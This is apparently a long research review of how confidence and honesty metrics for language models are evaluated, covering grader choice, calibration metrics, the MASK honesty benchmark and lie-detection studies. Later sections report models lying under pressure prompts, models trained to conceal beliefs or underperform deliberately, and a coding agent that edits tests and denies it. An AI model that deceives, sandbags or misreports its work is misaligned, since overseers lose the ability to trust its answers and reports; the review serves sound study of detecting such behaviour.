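A researcher can exploit all of this by trying several graders and publishing the most flattering result. To measure the possible gain, Ielanskyi and colleagues counted how often each of 14 confidence methods came in the top three, first with the average over many judge models and then with whichever grader suited the method best.

| Confidence method | Top-three rate, average of judges | Top-three rate, best grader |
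|---|---|---|
| Probability of the most likely answer (G-NLL) | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| Lowest token probability in the answer | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Length of the answer | 0.312 | 0.562 |
| TokenSAR, which weights tokens by importance | 0.062 | 0.062 |

The rate rose for 13 of the 14 methods. Some rise is unavoidable, because the best of several noisy results is better than their average even if no grader is biased. But a jump from 0.375 to 0.688 makes a middling method look like a leading one. Three of the same authors had earlier proposed G-NLL, so they were showing how easily someone could make their own method look better.

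### Several judges, exact checks and Elo ratings

Their first remedy is to use several judge models with different prompts, calculate the AUROC separately with each judge's labels, and average the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of the AUROC reached 0.04, about as large as the differences between many methods. Using four judges halved it, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. The judging for all their experiments cost about $40.

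The halving is less informative than it sounds because it would occur with any set of judges. Ielanskyi and colleagues collected 14 verdicts per answer, calculated the AUROC for each judge, and then drew sets of these AUROCs at random with replacement. The average of four such draws always has half the standard deviation of a single draw. Averaging makes the result depend less on which judge is picked, but it can't remove an error that all the judges share, such as rewarding the same mistake.

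Disagreement among judges can also reveal errors in the answer key. Ielanskyi and colleagues looked at the 15 trivia questions on which the judges disagreed most and found obvious faults in the answer key for most of them. One question asked which Canadian-born actor played an Irishman in *The Eagle Has Landed*, and the accepted answers included several names for the Scottish county of Sutherland. Another asked what kodkods, margays and caracals are, and the key read "(Wild) at".

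The second remedy is to choose tasks that a program can check exactly, so no grader is needed. The researchers used programming problems with unit tests and writing tasks with formal constraints, such as including certain words. On the writing tasks, most judge models ranked the confidence methods quite differently from the exact check. A text can satisfy every constraint while having nothing in common with the reference. Only the largest judges, with a prompt that presented the reference as one example, produced a ranking similar to that of the exact check.

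Exact checks show which method is best on those tasks, but that method may not be best on factual questions. Ielanskyi and colleagues found no method that was best everywhere. They also tried tests that need no correctness labels, such as whether uncertainty rises when the words of a passage are shuffled. These gave different results from all the other tests. For example, correcting for answer length helped on the shuffled passages but hurt almost everywhere else.

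With so many tasks and models, a paper can support nearly any ranking by choosing which rows of a large table to discuss. The third remedy is therefore to combine the results using Elo ratings, which chess organizations use to rank players. Each method starts at 1,000. The program picks a dataset, a model and two confidence methods at random, and the method with the higher score there wins the game. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected result for A is

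E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A's rating then changes by 2 × (result − E), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and B's changes by the opposite amount. The first winner gains one point. The ratings settle after 100,000 games. A 400-point lead then means the odds are about 10 to 1 that the higher-rated method does better on a random dataset and model.

Elo ratings can compare methods that researchers tested on only partly overlapping tasks, which average ranks can't easily do. But a win by 0.001 counts as much as a win by 0.2, and the ratings depend on the mix of tasks. Grading errors also affect the ratings, so if the grader penalizes long answers, methods that do the same will win more often. Ielanskyi and colleagues report separate ratings for each kind of task, which are safer to rely on than the overall rating.

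### Rephrased prompts and reworded answers

A confidence should not change because someone wrote "provide an answer to the question" instead of "answer the question". Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, test this along with two requirements that concern the answer. They define three scores:

- Robustness is 1 minus the standard deviation of the confidence across ten wordings of the instruction, counting only the wordings that led to equivalent answers.
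- Stability is 1 minus the standard deviation across equivalent answers to a single prompt, from ten sampled answers.
- Sensitivity measures how much more the confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. It compares the most common answer with the rarest.

All three are averages over questions, and none requires knowing which answers are right. A judge model, GPT-4o, decides which answers are equivalent.

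A simulation shows why they wanted the third score, sensitivity. Each simulated question has a difficulty, and a confidence method reports the chance of a right answer to that question without using the model's answer. The method has an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. The AUROC is high because most right answers come from easy questions and most wrong ones from hard questions. But the method assigns the same confidence to right and wrong answers to the same question, so its sensitivity is 0.

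Xia and colleagues then tested ten real methods on 11 language models and four sets of factual questions. The table gives averages over the models for one of the sets, PopQA.

| Confidence method | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Sequence likelihood after Platt scaling | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
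| Boosted token probability | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| P(True) | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Stated percentage | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| SAPLMA, a classifier reading the end of the answer | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| P(IK), a classifier reading only the question | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Attention score | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

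Every method does well on robustness and stability, and most do poorly on sensitivity, although there is no official pass mark. On PopQA, P(True) and sequence likelihood had the highest sensitivity. On SciQ, a set of science questions, SAPLMA had the highest sensitivity, 0.21, followed by P(True) with 0.18. P(IK) behaves just like the simulated method because neither method sees the answer.

A high robustness score is fairly easy to get. The standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 can't be much above 0.5, so the score hardly ever goes below 0.5, and a method that always reports the same number gets a perfect 1. Stated percentages were robust on PopQA but had the worst calibration in the table, because models gave nearly the same overconfident figure however the instruction was worded. The rewordings were also mild, since Xia and colleagues left the question itself unchanged in case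 larger changes altered its meaning.

All three scores depend partly on how widely a method spreads its confidences. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that stretches, squeezes or shifts the confidences without changing their order, and the AUROCs are identical before and after it. But robustness rises from 0.95 to 0.99 and sensitivity falls from 0.20 to 0.04, because the confidences now lie closer together. Dividing the differences by the spread of the confidences would make the methods easier to compare.

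Sensitivity also ignores whether the correct answer gets the higher confidence. If a model asked for Australia's capital answers "Canberra" seven times and "Sydney" three times, confidences of 0.9 and 0.4 give a sensitivity of 0.5 whichever answer gets the 0.9. If every sampled answer is wrong, a good method should give them all a low confidence, which makes its sensitivity zero. A low score is more worrying for a system that chooses among several answers than for one that only decides whether to show a single answer.

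Xia and colleagues left out self-consistency because their scores already rely on repeated sampling. They point out that self-consistency could also fail, since it would give the same confidence to two different answers that appear equally often.

### Metrics that measure different things

In the same table, ECE and AUROC rank the confidence methods very differently. The attention score has the best ECE (0.05) but the worst AUROC (0.61), while boosted token probability has one of the worst ECEs (0.58) but the second-best AUROC (0.86). The models and questions are the same, and only the method of computing confidence differs.

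Neither metric is faulty here. Boosted token probability ranks the answers well, but its values are far too high, a problem recalibration could largely correct. The attention score's values are close to the average accuracy but hardly separate right answers from wrong ones, and recalibration can't fix that.

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. When they estimated confidence from hedging words in the answers, the models' ranking by ECE was almost unrelated to their ranking by AUROC.

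Larger models generally had better AUROCs when confidence came from token probabilities or stated percentages, but some of the smallest models did surprisingly well when it came from hedging words. Tao and colleagues traced this to answers that ignored the instructions or contained no hedging. The judge model that rated the hedging tended to give such answers a high uncertainty, and many of them were wrong, so the small models' AUROC partly measured how well the judge detected malformed replies. Scoring only the well-formed replies would show how much of the small models' apparent advantage remains.

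Agreement between metrics also needs checking. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked ten open models 1,810 clinical questions and found that ECE and the Brier score ranked the models similarly, so in some analyses they measure calibration by averaging the two. But the Brier score doesn't measure calibration alone, so a perfectly calibrated model that always states 0.7 would get an average of about 0.105 instead of 0. The two metrics may also rank other models differently, since Ren and colleagues found a much lower correlation with accuracy for calibration error than for the Brier score.

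### Metrics that contradict each other about numbers

The largest comparison of this kind concerns regression, where a model predicts a number, such as the strength of a concrete sample, and a standard deviation for its likely error. In *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration*, Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of model on 16 real datasets. For each metric, they ranked the datasets by how well the model scored.

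The metrics formed two main groups. One contained the average size of the errors, the average stated standard deviation, and several proper scoring rules, including the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score to numbers. The other contained metrics that work like ECE, such as checks of whether 90% intervals contain 90% of the true values. Metrics within a group mostly agreed, but some correlations between the groups were moderately negative, so their rankings were partly reversed. For one dataset, the model scored among the best on the scoring rules and the worst on the ECE-like metrics.

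This is weaker evidence against the metrics than it appears, because the study ranks datasets rather than competing models. CRPS has the same units as the predicted quantity. If a dataset recorded a power plant's output in kilowatts instead of megawatts, its CRPS would be a thousand times larger, even if the forecasts were the same. Wibbeke and colleagues divide each metric by its average over all datasets, but that does not remove the differences in units between datasets. Those differences may therefore explain part of the agreement within the first group of metrics and part of its disagreement with the second.

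Their recalibration experiment avoids this problem by comparing each model with itself. They applied four recalibration methods and counted any change of more than 3% in a metric. For nearly every dataset and method, at least one metric improved while another got worse, so someone promoting a recalibration method could almost always find a metric that favored it.

To find out which metrics were wrong, Wibbeke and colleagues simulated predictions known to be well calibrated, with errors that matched the stated standard deviations. They then distorted them in four ways, such as multiplying every standard deviation or every prediction by 0.9. A metric seemed faulty if its score improved after a distortion.

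That conclusion is premature for the scoring rules. Suppose the true value is 2, and predictions scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1, which the model states correctly. Multiplying the predictions by 0.9 shifts them by 0.2 on average but reduces their scatter to 0.9, so the typical error falls from 1 to √(0.2² + 0.9²), or about 0.92, and the expected CRPS improves by about 8%. The stated standard deviation of 1 is now slightly too large, so a calibration metric should get worse. Both metrics respond correctly to what they measure. Multiplying by 0.9 reduces the typical error whenever the true value is within about 4.4 standard deviations of zero, so this effect could explain some of the cases that Wibbeke and colleagues count as mistakes.

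The ECE-like metrics have a real fault in another scenario. Wibbeke and colleagues multiplied the standard deviations by factors from 0.9 to 1.1, which makes some predictions overconfident and others underconfident. These errors cancel in a metric that pools all the predictions to check how often intervals contain the truth. Some of the metrics even improved, although by their own definition of calibration they should have got worse.

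A disagreement between metrics can be sorted out in two steps. The first is to compare the formulas to see whether the metrics have the same target. If they do, the second is to construct a case where the target's true value is known and check which metric moves the wrong way. Counting how many metrics agree can't replace this check. For example, the expected normalized calibration error, which groups predictions by stated standard deviation and compares it with the actual error in each group, disagreed with most other metrics on ten synthetic datasets. It was still among the most dependable when the damage to the predictions was known, and Wibbeke and colleagues recommend it. Their test suits it, though, because most of the damage was a mismatch between stated and actual error, which is what it measures. Even then, results on fewer than about 500 cases were unstable.

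### Rank-calibration as a common yardstick

Confidence methods with different scales are hard to compare by ECE. AUROC requires each answer to be judged right or wrong, and the threshold for that judgment can change how the methods rank. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, scored GPT-3.5's answers to 11,322 trivia questions with ROUGE-L and varied the threshold for a right answer. The probability of the whole answer was the worst of the confidence methods at thresholds below 0.2 and the best at thresholds above 0.8. Answer length probably contributes, since the reference answers are so short that only short answers can reach a high ROUGE-L score.

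Their alternative, rank-calibration, requires only that answers with lower uncertainty be better on average. The grade can be any number, so no threshold is needed, and the uncertainty can be on any scale. For each answer, they compare the share of answers whose uncertainty is at most as high with the share whose expected grade is at least as high. If the expected grade always rises as uncertainty falls, the two shares are equal. The rank-calibration error (RCE) is the average absolute difference between them.

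To estimate it, they sort the answers by uncertainty into equal-sized bins and compare each bin's rank by uncertainty with its rank by average grade. Suppose five bins, from least to most uncertain, have average grades of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3. The third and fourth bins are each one place off, which counts as 0.25 because there are four other bins. The other three are in place, so the RCE is (0.25 + 0.25) / 5 = 0.1.

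Huang and colleagues prove that when grades are simply right or wrong, an RCE of zero means some order-preserving rescaling of the uncertainty would give a perfectly calibrated confidence. In the same setting, the size of one error doesn't determine the size of the other. For any two values above 0 and up to 0.5, they can construct a confidence with the first value as its RCE and the second as its ECE. A low RCE is therefore encouraging for a developer who can recalibrate, but it doesn't guarantee that users can rely on the numbers as they are.

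RCE also does not measure how much the grades differ. Bins with average grades of 0.72, 0.71, 0.69, 0.70 and 0.68 have the same RCE of 0.1 as the five bins above, although the uncertainty is now almost useless for predicting quality. AUROC would easily distinguish the two cases.

The estimate is also too low on average when the uncertainty measure is unrelated to the grades. The true RCE is then 0.5, because every answer has the same expected grade. But in a finite test, the bins' average grades differ slightly by chance and fall in a random order, so with 20 bins the estimated RCE averages about 0.35. Testing more answers doesn't fix this, because the order stays random however small the differences become. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't analyzed the estimate's statistical behavior thoroughly.

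Even without the threshold, the results still depend on the grader. Huang and colleagues used automatic scores and had no human grades. On one set of reading questions answered by Llama 2, a method based on how much sampled answers differ had an RCE of 0.065 when a text-similarity model graded the answers, close to the best method's 0.048. When the grader was METEOR, a word-overlap score, the same method's RCE was 0.303, the worst of the five methods tested.

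## Honesty scores checked against labels, self-reports and known beliefs

Nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, so studies of honesty metrics have compared the metrics' labels with human judgments, models' later reports about their own answers, and model beliefs that the researchers tried to establish in advance.

Most of this evidence is about MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's statements with its beliefs. Ren and colleagues released it in March 2025 and revised it in January 2026.

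### How MASK labels an answer

Every item has a proposition with one value left blank, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was ___". A person writes a pressure prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate the value. Here, the prompt might ask the model to write for a politician who wants the rate to look low.

In separate conversations, the pipeline prompts the model for the rate three times without any such motive and adds two questions about related details. If all the answers are consistent, it records the value, say 11.4%, as the model's belief.

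A judge model then converts each response into a value for the blank, with GPT-4o handling yes-or-no propositions and o3-mini handling numerical ones. If the recorded belief is 11.4%, an answer of 4% under pressure counts as a lie, an answer of 11.4% counts as honest, and an answer with no figure counts as evasive. If the model has no consistent belief, its response is never counted as a lie.

The true rate affects only the separate accuracy score, so a wrong answer key leaves the honesty labels unchanged.

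MASK has 1,500 items, 1,000 of them public. According to *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, the prompt supplies the relevant fact in 274 of the public items. These items have no belief questions, and MASK treats the supplied fact as the model's belief.

### Agreement with human labels

Ren and colleagues compared the judges' labels with human labels on 150 examples and found 86.4% agreement. With so few examples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 91%.

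The agreement rate is good evidence that the judges classify responses much as people do, but it doesn't show whether their errors raise or lower the measured share of lies. MASK labels 44.5% of GPT-4o's responses as lies. If 13.6% of its labels were wrong and every error were an evasion mislabeled as a lie, the true share would be about 31%. If the judges missed as many lies as they wrongly flagged, the share would hardly change. A table of how often the judges confuse lies, evasions and honest answers would show how far the errors shift the share.

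The human labels also can't confirm what the model believed. A person can see that 4% contradicts 11.4%, but can't tell any better than the judge whether the model believed 11.4%.

### Asking the model afterwards

To check the labels without relying on the judge's comparison, Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o about its own answers. After each response to a pressure prompt, they sent a follow-up message meant to remove the pressure, for example by taking the model out of its role. They counted a reply that began with "Answer: No" as an admission of lying. When they left out evasions, these self-reports matched the labels in 83.6% of cases.

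The right baseline for this figure is about 67%, not 50%. Lies make up 67% of the GPT-4o responses that MASK labels as either honest or lies, so a model that always said it had lied would match the labels that often. The real self-reports disagree with the labels about half as often as that model would. The two different procedures therefore pick out largely the same answers, which is useful convergent evidence.

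Recognising afterwards that 4% was wrong doesn't show that GPT-4o meant to deceive anyone. It could recognise the error whether it had written the figure to mislead, by mistake or as part of a role.

Some models also confess to things they haven't done. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, asked the standard Llama 3.3 70B model 22 yes-or-no questions about its goals and training. The model falsely confessed on four, claiming for instance to have a hidden objective. On 11 questions about deliberately underperforming in tests, it made three false confessions and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B made six, while Gemma 3 27B and two GPT-OSS models made none.

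These questions concern a model's training, which is harder for it to report on accurately than an answer it has just given, and they don't test GPT-4o. But the answers show that anyone who uses self-reports as a standard should first measure how often the model falsely confesses.

### Whether the score responds to honesty training

A valid honesty score should rise when researchers make a model more honest. When Ren and colleagues began the pressure prompts with an instruction to be honest and truthful, the score rose by 12.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and by 8.8% for the 13-billion-parameter version. They also trained the models to bring their internal activations closer to those produced by honest prompts, which raised the scores by 6.6% and 13.1% respectively.

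The score moved in the expected direction each time. But it also rises when a model switches from lying to evading, so these gains alone don't show that the models gave more honest answers.

Another check compared how often models lied with their stated preferences. The researchers asked models to choose between outcomes, some describing honest acts, such as returning a lost wallet, and others dishonest ones, such as falsifying a financial report. Models with a stronger preference for the honest outcomes lied less. The correlation was −0.519 when the analysis included items on which a model had no consistent belief, and stronger without them. This agreement is encouraging, but both measures rely on what a model writes, and a model can state a preference it doesn't act on.

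Ren and colleagues also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted an item as a lie if any of the ten responses was a lie. GPT-4o's share of lies rose from 44.5% to 63.0%. If every item had a 44.5% chance of producing a lie on each run, nearly all of them would have produced at least one. But more than a third produced none, so whether GPT-4o lies depends heavily on the item and not just on chance.

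### The dispute over one minus the share of lies

MASK's headline honesty score is one minus the share of lies. Honest answers, evasions and items without a consistent belief all count the same, so a model that evades every question scores 100%.

A model that answers at random also scores well. On a yes-or-no proposition, it gives the same answer to all three neutral questions a quarter of the time, and under pressure it then contradicts that answer half the time. At most one item in eight therefore counts as a lie, so the model scores at least 87.5%. The two extra belief questions can only raise its score.

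The paper's results for 32 models show the effect. The last column gives an alternative score that a reader proposed in response to the benchmark's announcement.

| Model | Honest | Lies | Neither | 1 − lies | Honest / (honest + lies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 15.9% | 15.4% | 68.7% | 84.6% | 51% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.5% | 21.5% | 51.0% | 78.5% | 56% |
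| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 55.5% | 33% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0% | 18% |

The two smallest models have the best headline scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave by far the most honest answers but comes eighth.

The reader's score is the number of honest answers divided by the number of honest answers plus lies, ignoring everything else. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first on this score. By the reader's calculation, the correlation between honesty and accuracy also weakens from −0.72 to −0.57, because small models no longer gain from having inconsistent beliefs.

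Ren and colleagues replied that the two scores were equally valid. They had tried a similar version, which dropped the items without a consistent belief but kept the evasions, and the results were qualitatively similar. They hadn't made it the main score because they were unsure whether it was fair to compare models on different sets of items. They also defended the treatment of evasion, arguing that a model that always evades tells no lies of commission. They acknowledged that MASK counts lies of omission as evasion, although these can also mislead people.

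The reply is convincing if the score measures how rarely a model lies. It is less convincing for an "honesty score", which many readers will take to mean that the model tells them what it believes. A score based on that reading is also flawed, because a model that gives one honest answer and evades the rest scores 100%.

The share of honest answers, the simplest measure, has a correlation with accuracy of about 0.21 across the 32 models, which is too weak to distinguish from zero. In the same table, the correlation is −0.70 for one minus the share of lies. Whether more accurate models look less honest therefore depends largely on how the score treats responses that are neither honest nor lies. *Smarter models lie less*, a reader's analysis of the public leaderboard, criticizes the leaderboard for publishing only the headline score and omitting the share of honest answers. Publishing the shares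 of honest answers, lies and other responses would let readers choose which measure to use.

### Whether honesty falls with scale

Ren and colleagues also found that the amount of computation used in training had a correlation of 0.873 with accuracy and −0.599 with honesty. Unlike TruthfulQA, MASK doesn't give models higher honesty scores for knowing more.

But a strong negative correlation isn't independence either. Part of the correlation arises because larger models pass the belief check more often, and only a model that passes can be counted as lying. Dropping the items without a consistent belief weakened the correlation but left it negative. Using the ten-run version of the score as well eliminated it.

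Their own claims reflect this. In the benchmark's announcement, they wrote that they were confident that honesty doesn't improve with scale, but not that it declines. In the revised paper, the caption for the main result says that scale "does not always deter intentional falsehoods from models", which allows for some large models being more honest.

Later results support the cautious wording. *Smarter models lie less* compared the leaderboard's honesty scores with three capability benchmarks. The correlation was 0.52 for ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, and 0.47 for LiveBench, but only 0.15 for Humanity's Last Exam, where the interval included zero. The leaderboard may differ from the original sample because it includes few models that are too weak to hold a consistent belief. Developers may also have improved their honesty training.

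*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* added seven newer models to the original comparison. Most followed the original pattern of lower honesty with more training compute, and several fell on or below the trend line, but two were substantially more honest than the trend predicted and were also among the most accurate. According to the replication, estimates of training compute are uncertain, and models that differ in compute also differ in data and later training. The two exceptions show that more compute doesn't necessarily lower honesty, but not what made those models different.

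### How strictly to judge a belief

The belief check can change a model's score even if its answers under pressure stay the same. The Inspect Evals version of *MASK*, built in the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, at first judged beliefs more strictly than the original. The developer fixed this after a user noticed the difference.

An overly strict belief check makes models look more honest because it records some lies as items without a belief, which don't count as lies. It also lowers accuracy, because those items count as incorrect in the accuracy score. For example, if a stricter check discarded a fifth of the beliefs that GPT-4o contradicted, the model's share of lies would fall from 44.5% to 35.6% and its honesty score would rise from 55.5% to 64.4%.

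A check that is too lenient counts a guess as a belief and a later change of guess as a lie. No threshold is obviously correct, so it makes sense to report how much the score changes across several. This is easy to test in Inspect Evals, which lets users change the number of belief questions and the judge models.

### Contradictions in role-play

Many pressure prompts assign the model a role. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, question whether a false statement made in that role is a lie.

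Smith and colleagues give the example of a MASK item in which the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House. Only the agent knows there has been an incident, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a narrated scene in which the agent assured the President that they were. MASK would label this a lie because it contradicts the facts in the prompt. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was talking to the President. They compare it to an actor or novelist, who speaks or writes falsehoods without expecting the audience to believe them.

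Researchers showed several Google models the MASK prompts and asked whether each was likely to appear in real use. All the models except Gemma rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than a control set of prompts from real developers. The researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess each prompt writer's job. It often guessed AI safety researcher or AI engineer for the MASK prompts, but rarely for the control set. Recent models often identify prompts as likely tests, so their answers may not show how they would behave with real users.

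Smith and colleagues point out that asking the question may have prompted the doubts, and that a model might never consider whether a scenario is realistic while acting in it. Ren and colleagues had tried to prevent the problem by filtering out obviously fictional scenarios and prompts that told the model to lie, but the guesses suggest that the filter only partly worked.

GPT-4o's later self-reports can't resolve this. An actor asked after the play whether the lines were true would also answer no.

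If a company has a chatbot speak as its sales representative, customers can be misled whether or not the model regards the role as fiction, so a contradiction under a role-play prompt is a relevant failure for that use. The same contradiction is weaker evidence that the model would deceive its developers for reasons of its own, the risk Smith and colleagues care about most.

Anthropic makes a more modest claim for the labels. It used MASK scenarios for part of a collection of about 200,000 labelled examples. It argues that something has gone wrong when a model contradicts its neutral answer under pressure and stands by the contradiction, whether one calls that lying or inconsistency. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* describes a lie-detection competition that labelled responses similarly. The organisers asked a model the same thing several times without pressure, and labelled a later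 response a lie if the model consistently contradicted its earlier answer. These procedures can establish that a model contradicted itself, but showing that it intended to deceive takes more evidence.

### Prompts that change what a model believes

A statement that contradicts a belief the model expressed earlier may not be a lie if the prompt changed that belief. MASK measures beliefs in one conversation and applies pressure in another, so its results rely on the assumption that the belief carries over.

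Smith and colleagues found a case where this assumption seems to fail. They told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. When asked who it was, Gemini said Qwen, which contradicts what it says without the prompt. But they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, though strong evidence or prompts that resembled jailbreaks worked. They suggest that the prompt had changed Gemini's belief about its identity, which would make the answer an honest error.

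The MASK roles were much easier to undo. After Gemini had answered in one of them, the message "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. Telling the model to pretend to be Qwen was also less effective than telling it that it was Qwen. Apparently a prompt can either change what the model believes or only give it a role to play, and in both cases its answer contradicts the one it gives to a neutral prompt.

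Gemini might simply have been obeying its system prompt. Smith and colleagues reply that obedience alone would have made it equally persistent in every condition, but it was less persistent when told to pretend or to play an implausible character. This is reasonable evidence but not conclusive, because a model may follow a plausible instruction more faithfully than an odd one.

They use a practical definition of belief from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a system has a belief to the extent that assuming it does helps predict the system's behavior. We can often infer an animal's belief from its actions because its motive is fairly clear. A dog that runs to an empty bowl probably wants food and believes the bowl contains some. With a language model, both the belief and the motive are uncertain, so several combinations of the two may explain the same answer. In a plain conversation,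 the model also does nothing except make statements, so there is little to check those statements against.

Smith and colleagues see more promise in agents that take actions as well as produce text. If a coding agent edits the tests and then reports that it left them alone, the record of its actions directly contradicts its report. But these cases can also be hard to label, because the agent may have misunderstood the task or learned a habit that was rewarded in training.

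### A wrong answer is not always a lie

Some lie-detection tests infer a lie when a model wrongly answers a question it could answer before. Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of such tests, includes Harm Pressure, which asks multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. If a model answers correctly when the question is harmless in tone but incorrectly when the user states a harmful purpose, the test labels the second answer a lie.

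Smith and colleagues tried an earlier version of this test on Gemma 3 27B. The prompt required a single-letter answer and said that a wrong answer would prevent harm. Gemma often gave a wrong letter, then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. An attempt to deceive the user would be unlikely to include that explanation. Smith and colleagues suggest that Gemma was following the instruction to reply with a letter while also trying to refuse. They acknowledge that other models may have understood the prompt differently. The test's creators have since made it less heavy-handed.

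Errors in the answer key can also produce false labels. Cooney and colleagues had a model check the underlying question set, and it flagged 20% of the questions as having a wrong official answer and another 10% as having several correct answers or none. Their spot checks found a similar error rate. In the Harm Pressure examples from Llama 3.3 70B, the checking model disagreed with the official answer for 13% of the responses labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies.

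Errors in the official answers would be concentrated among the responses labelled lies. If the official answer is wrong, a model that happens to give it once and the right answer later appears to have switched from a true answer to a false one. If 34% of the responses labelled lies were honest, even a perfect lie detector would flag only the other 66%, so its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of labelled lies it flags and the share of labelled honest answers it clears) would be at most 0.83.

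MASK avoids this problem by comparing the statement with the model's own answer, but it doesn't distinguish a firm belief from a guess that the model happened to repeat.

### Models trained to lie

Researchers have tried to get more reliable labels by training a model to hide something. For example, they train it to assume that every user is female and to deny knowing the user's gender. If the training works, the denial is a lie, so its label is known in advance.

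However, the training may teach only the denial. A model trained to call the sky green might still believe the sky is blue, might now believe it is green, or might have learned a reflex with no belief behind it. Smith and colleagues compare the reflex to an opossum misleading predators by instinctively playing dead, and contrast it with a poker player who bluffs because of what an opponent will think. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice has probably learned a reflex like the opossum's.

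Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available models trained to deceive or conceal. For most of the families, they found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. They judged that no family had strong enough evidence of such beliefs to be used for testing a detector meant to support confident claims about what models believe.

For three of the families, the developers checked only the behavior. One team wrote that its models probably didn't think of themselves as underperforming on purpose. Other developers went further. In one family, the model gives hints about a secret word that never appears in its training data, so it can't have memorised the word. But it might still have learned which hints to give without representing the secret as something it was hiding.

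The best evidence came from the models that conceal the user's gender. Their developers had tested them on requests where gender matters but nobody asks about it. Cooney and colleagues made a harder set of such requests, including translations into French, where "I went" has a different form for a female speaker. On these, the original model trained to assume a female user still assumed a male one 23% of the time. A later model trained to assume a male user did so 49% of the time.

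The other models may still have held a belief. The requests made gender relevant but rarely necessary, so even a model with a firm belief could answer many of them without revealing it. The 23% is stronger evidence against a belief, because there the model acted on the opposite of what it was supposed to believe.

### Building models with verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models of their own, with seven kinds of hidden behavior. They started from two Qwen models that write out their reasoning before answering. For each behavior, they wrote instructions telling the model to reason openly about its secret but deny it in the final answer. They collected responses to about 2,000 questions, had another model edit them lightly, and trained the Qwen model on the edited responses with the instructions removed.

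The trained models' reasoning directly contradicts their answers. When asked whether the user is male or female, one model writes in its reasoning that it knows the user is female and should deny it, then answers that it has no information about the user's gender. The researchers discarded any response whose reasoning didn't clearly show the belief.

The reasoning could be a learned routine, since the training had included it. This was tested with the requests where gender matters only indirectly. The models based on Qwen 3.5 acted on the intended gender in 60% of cases, and those based on Qwen 3.6 did so in 78%. Models trained to fail English mathematics questions reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems, including some disguised as interview puzzles. These results make a simple reflex less likely, because the belief affected tasks that the training hadn't covered.

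This kind of verification is partly circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. To prove that a model is lying, a researcher has to detect its contrary belief somehow. The test set therefore contains only lies that at least one method can expose, and these may be easier to detect than the cases that matter most.

The choice of method can also favor a particular detector. The researchers tested four detectors, first on models that a prompt had told to lie and then on their trained models:

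| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on activations after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The figures are median balanced accuracies, where 0.5 is chance. The fourth detector, a judge model that reads the reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained models. But the researchers had selected those models' responses by reading the same reasoning, so the score is partly a result of that selection. Campbell and Fiske warned about this effect of shared method.

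The low scores are easier to interpret than failures on earlier models. Those models may never have held a belief that contradicted their answers, so a detector that found nothing might have been right. Here, there is decent evidence that the model is lying. Training isn't the only explanation for the drop, though. When the researchers produced the gender secret with a prompt instead of training, the probe on the answer and the classifier still performed at about chance, so they seem to handle this kind of secret badly however it arises. But the "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training caused its decline.

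The two Qwen models are closely related, and the training copied behavior that instructions had first produced. Lies that arise in other ways, for example because a developer accidentally rewarded them, may differ. Cooney and colleagues also warn that some of their lie labels may be wrong.

### Censored models as a natural test case

Researchers can use censored models to study concealment that no researcher designed. Several Chinese chatbots, for example, either refuse to discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989 or repeat the official account. The events are so widely documented that a model trained on large amounts of text has very probably encountered them, which gives an independent reason to think it knows more than it states.

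That reason isn't enough to call a denial a lie. A refusal makes no false claim, and later training could have changed the model's belief or taught it a fixed response to certain words. Smith and colleagues note a similar ambiguity after ordinary safety training, when models sometimes deny abilities they plainly have.

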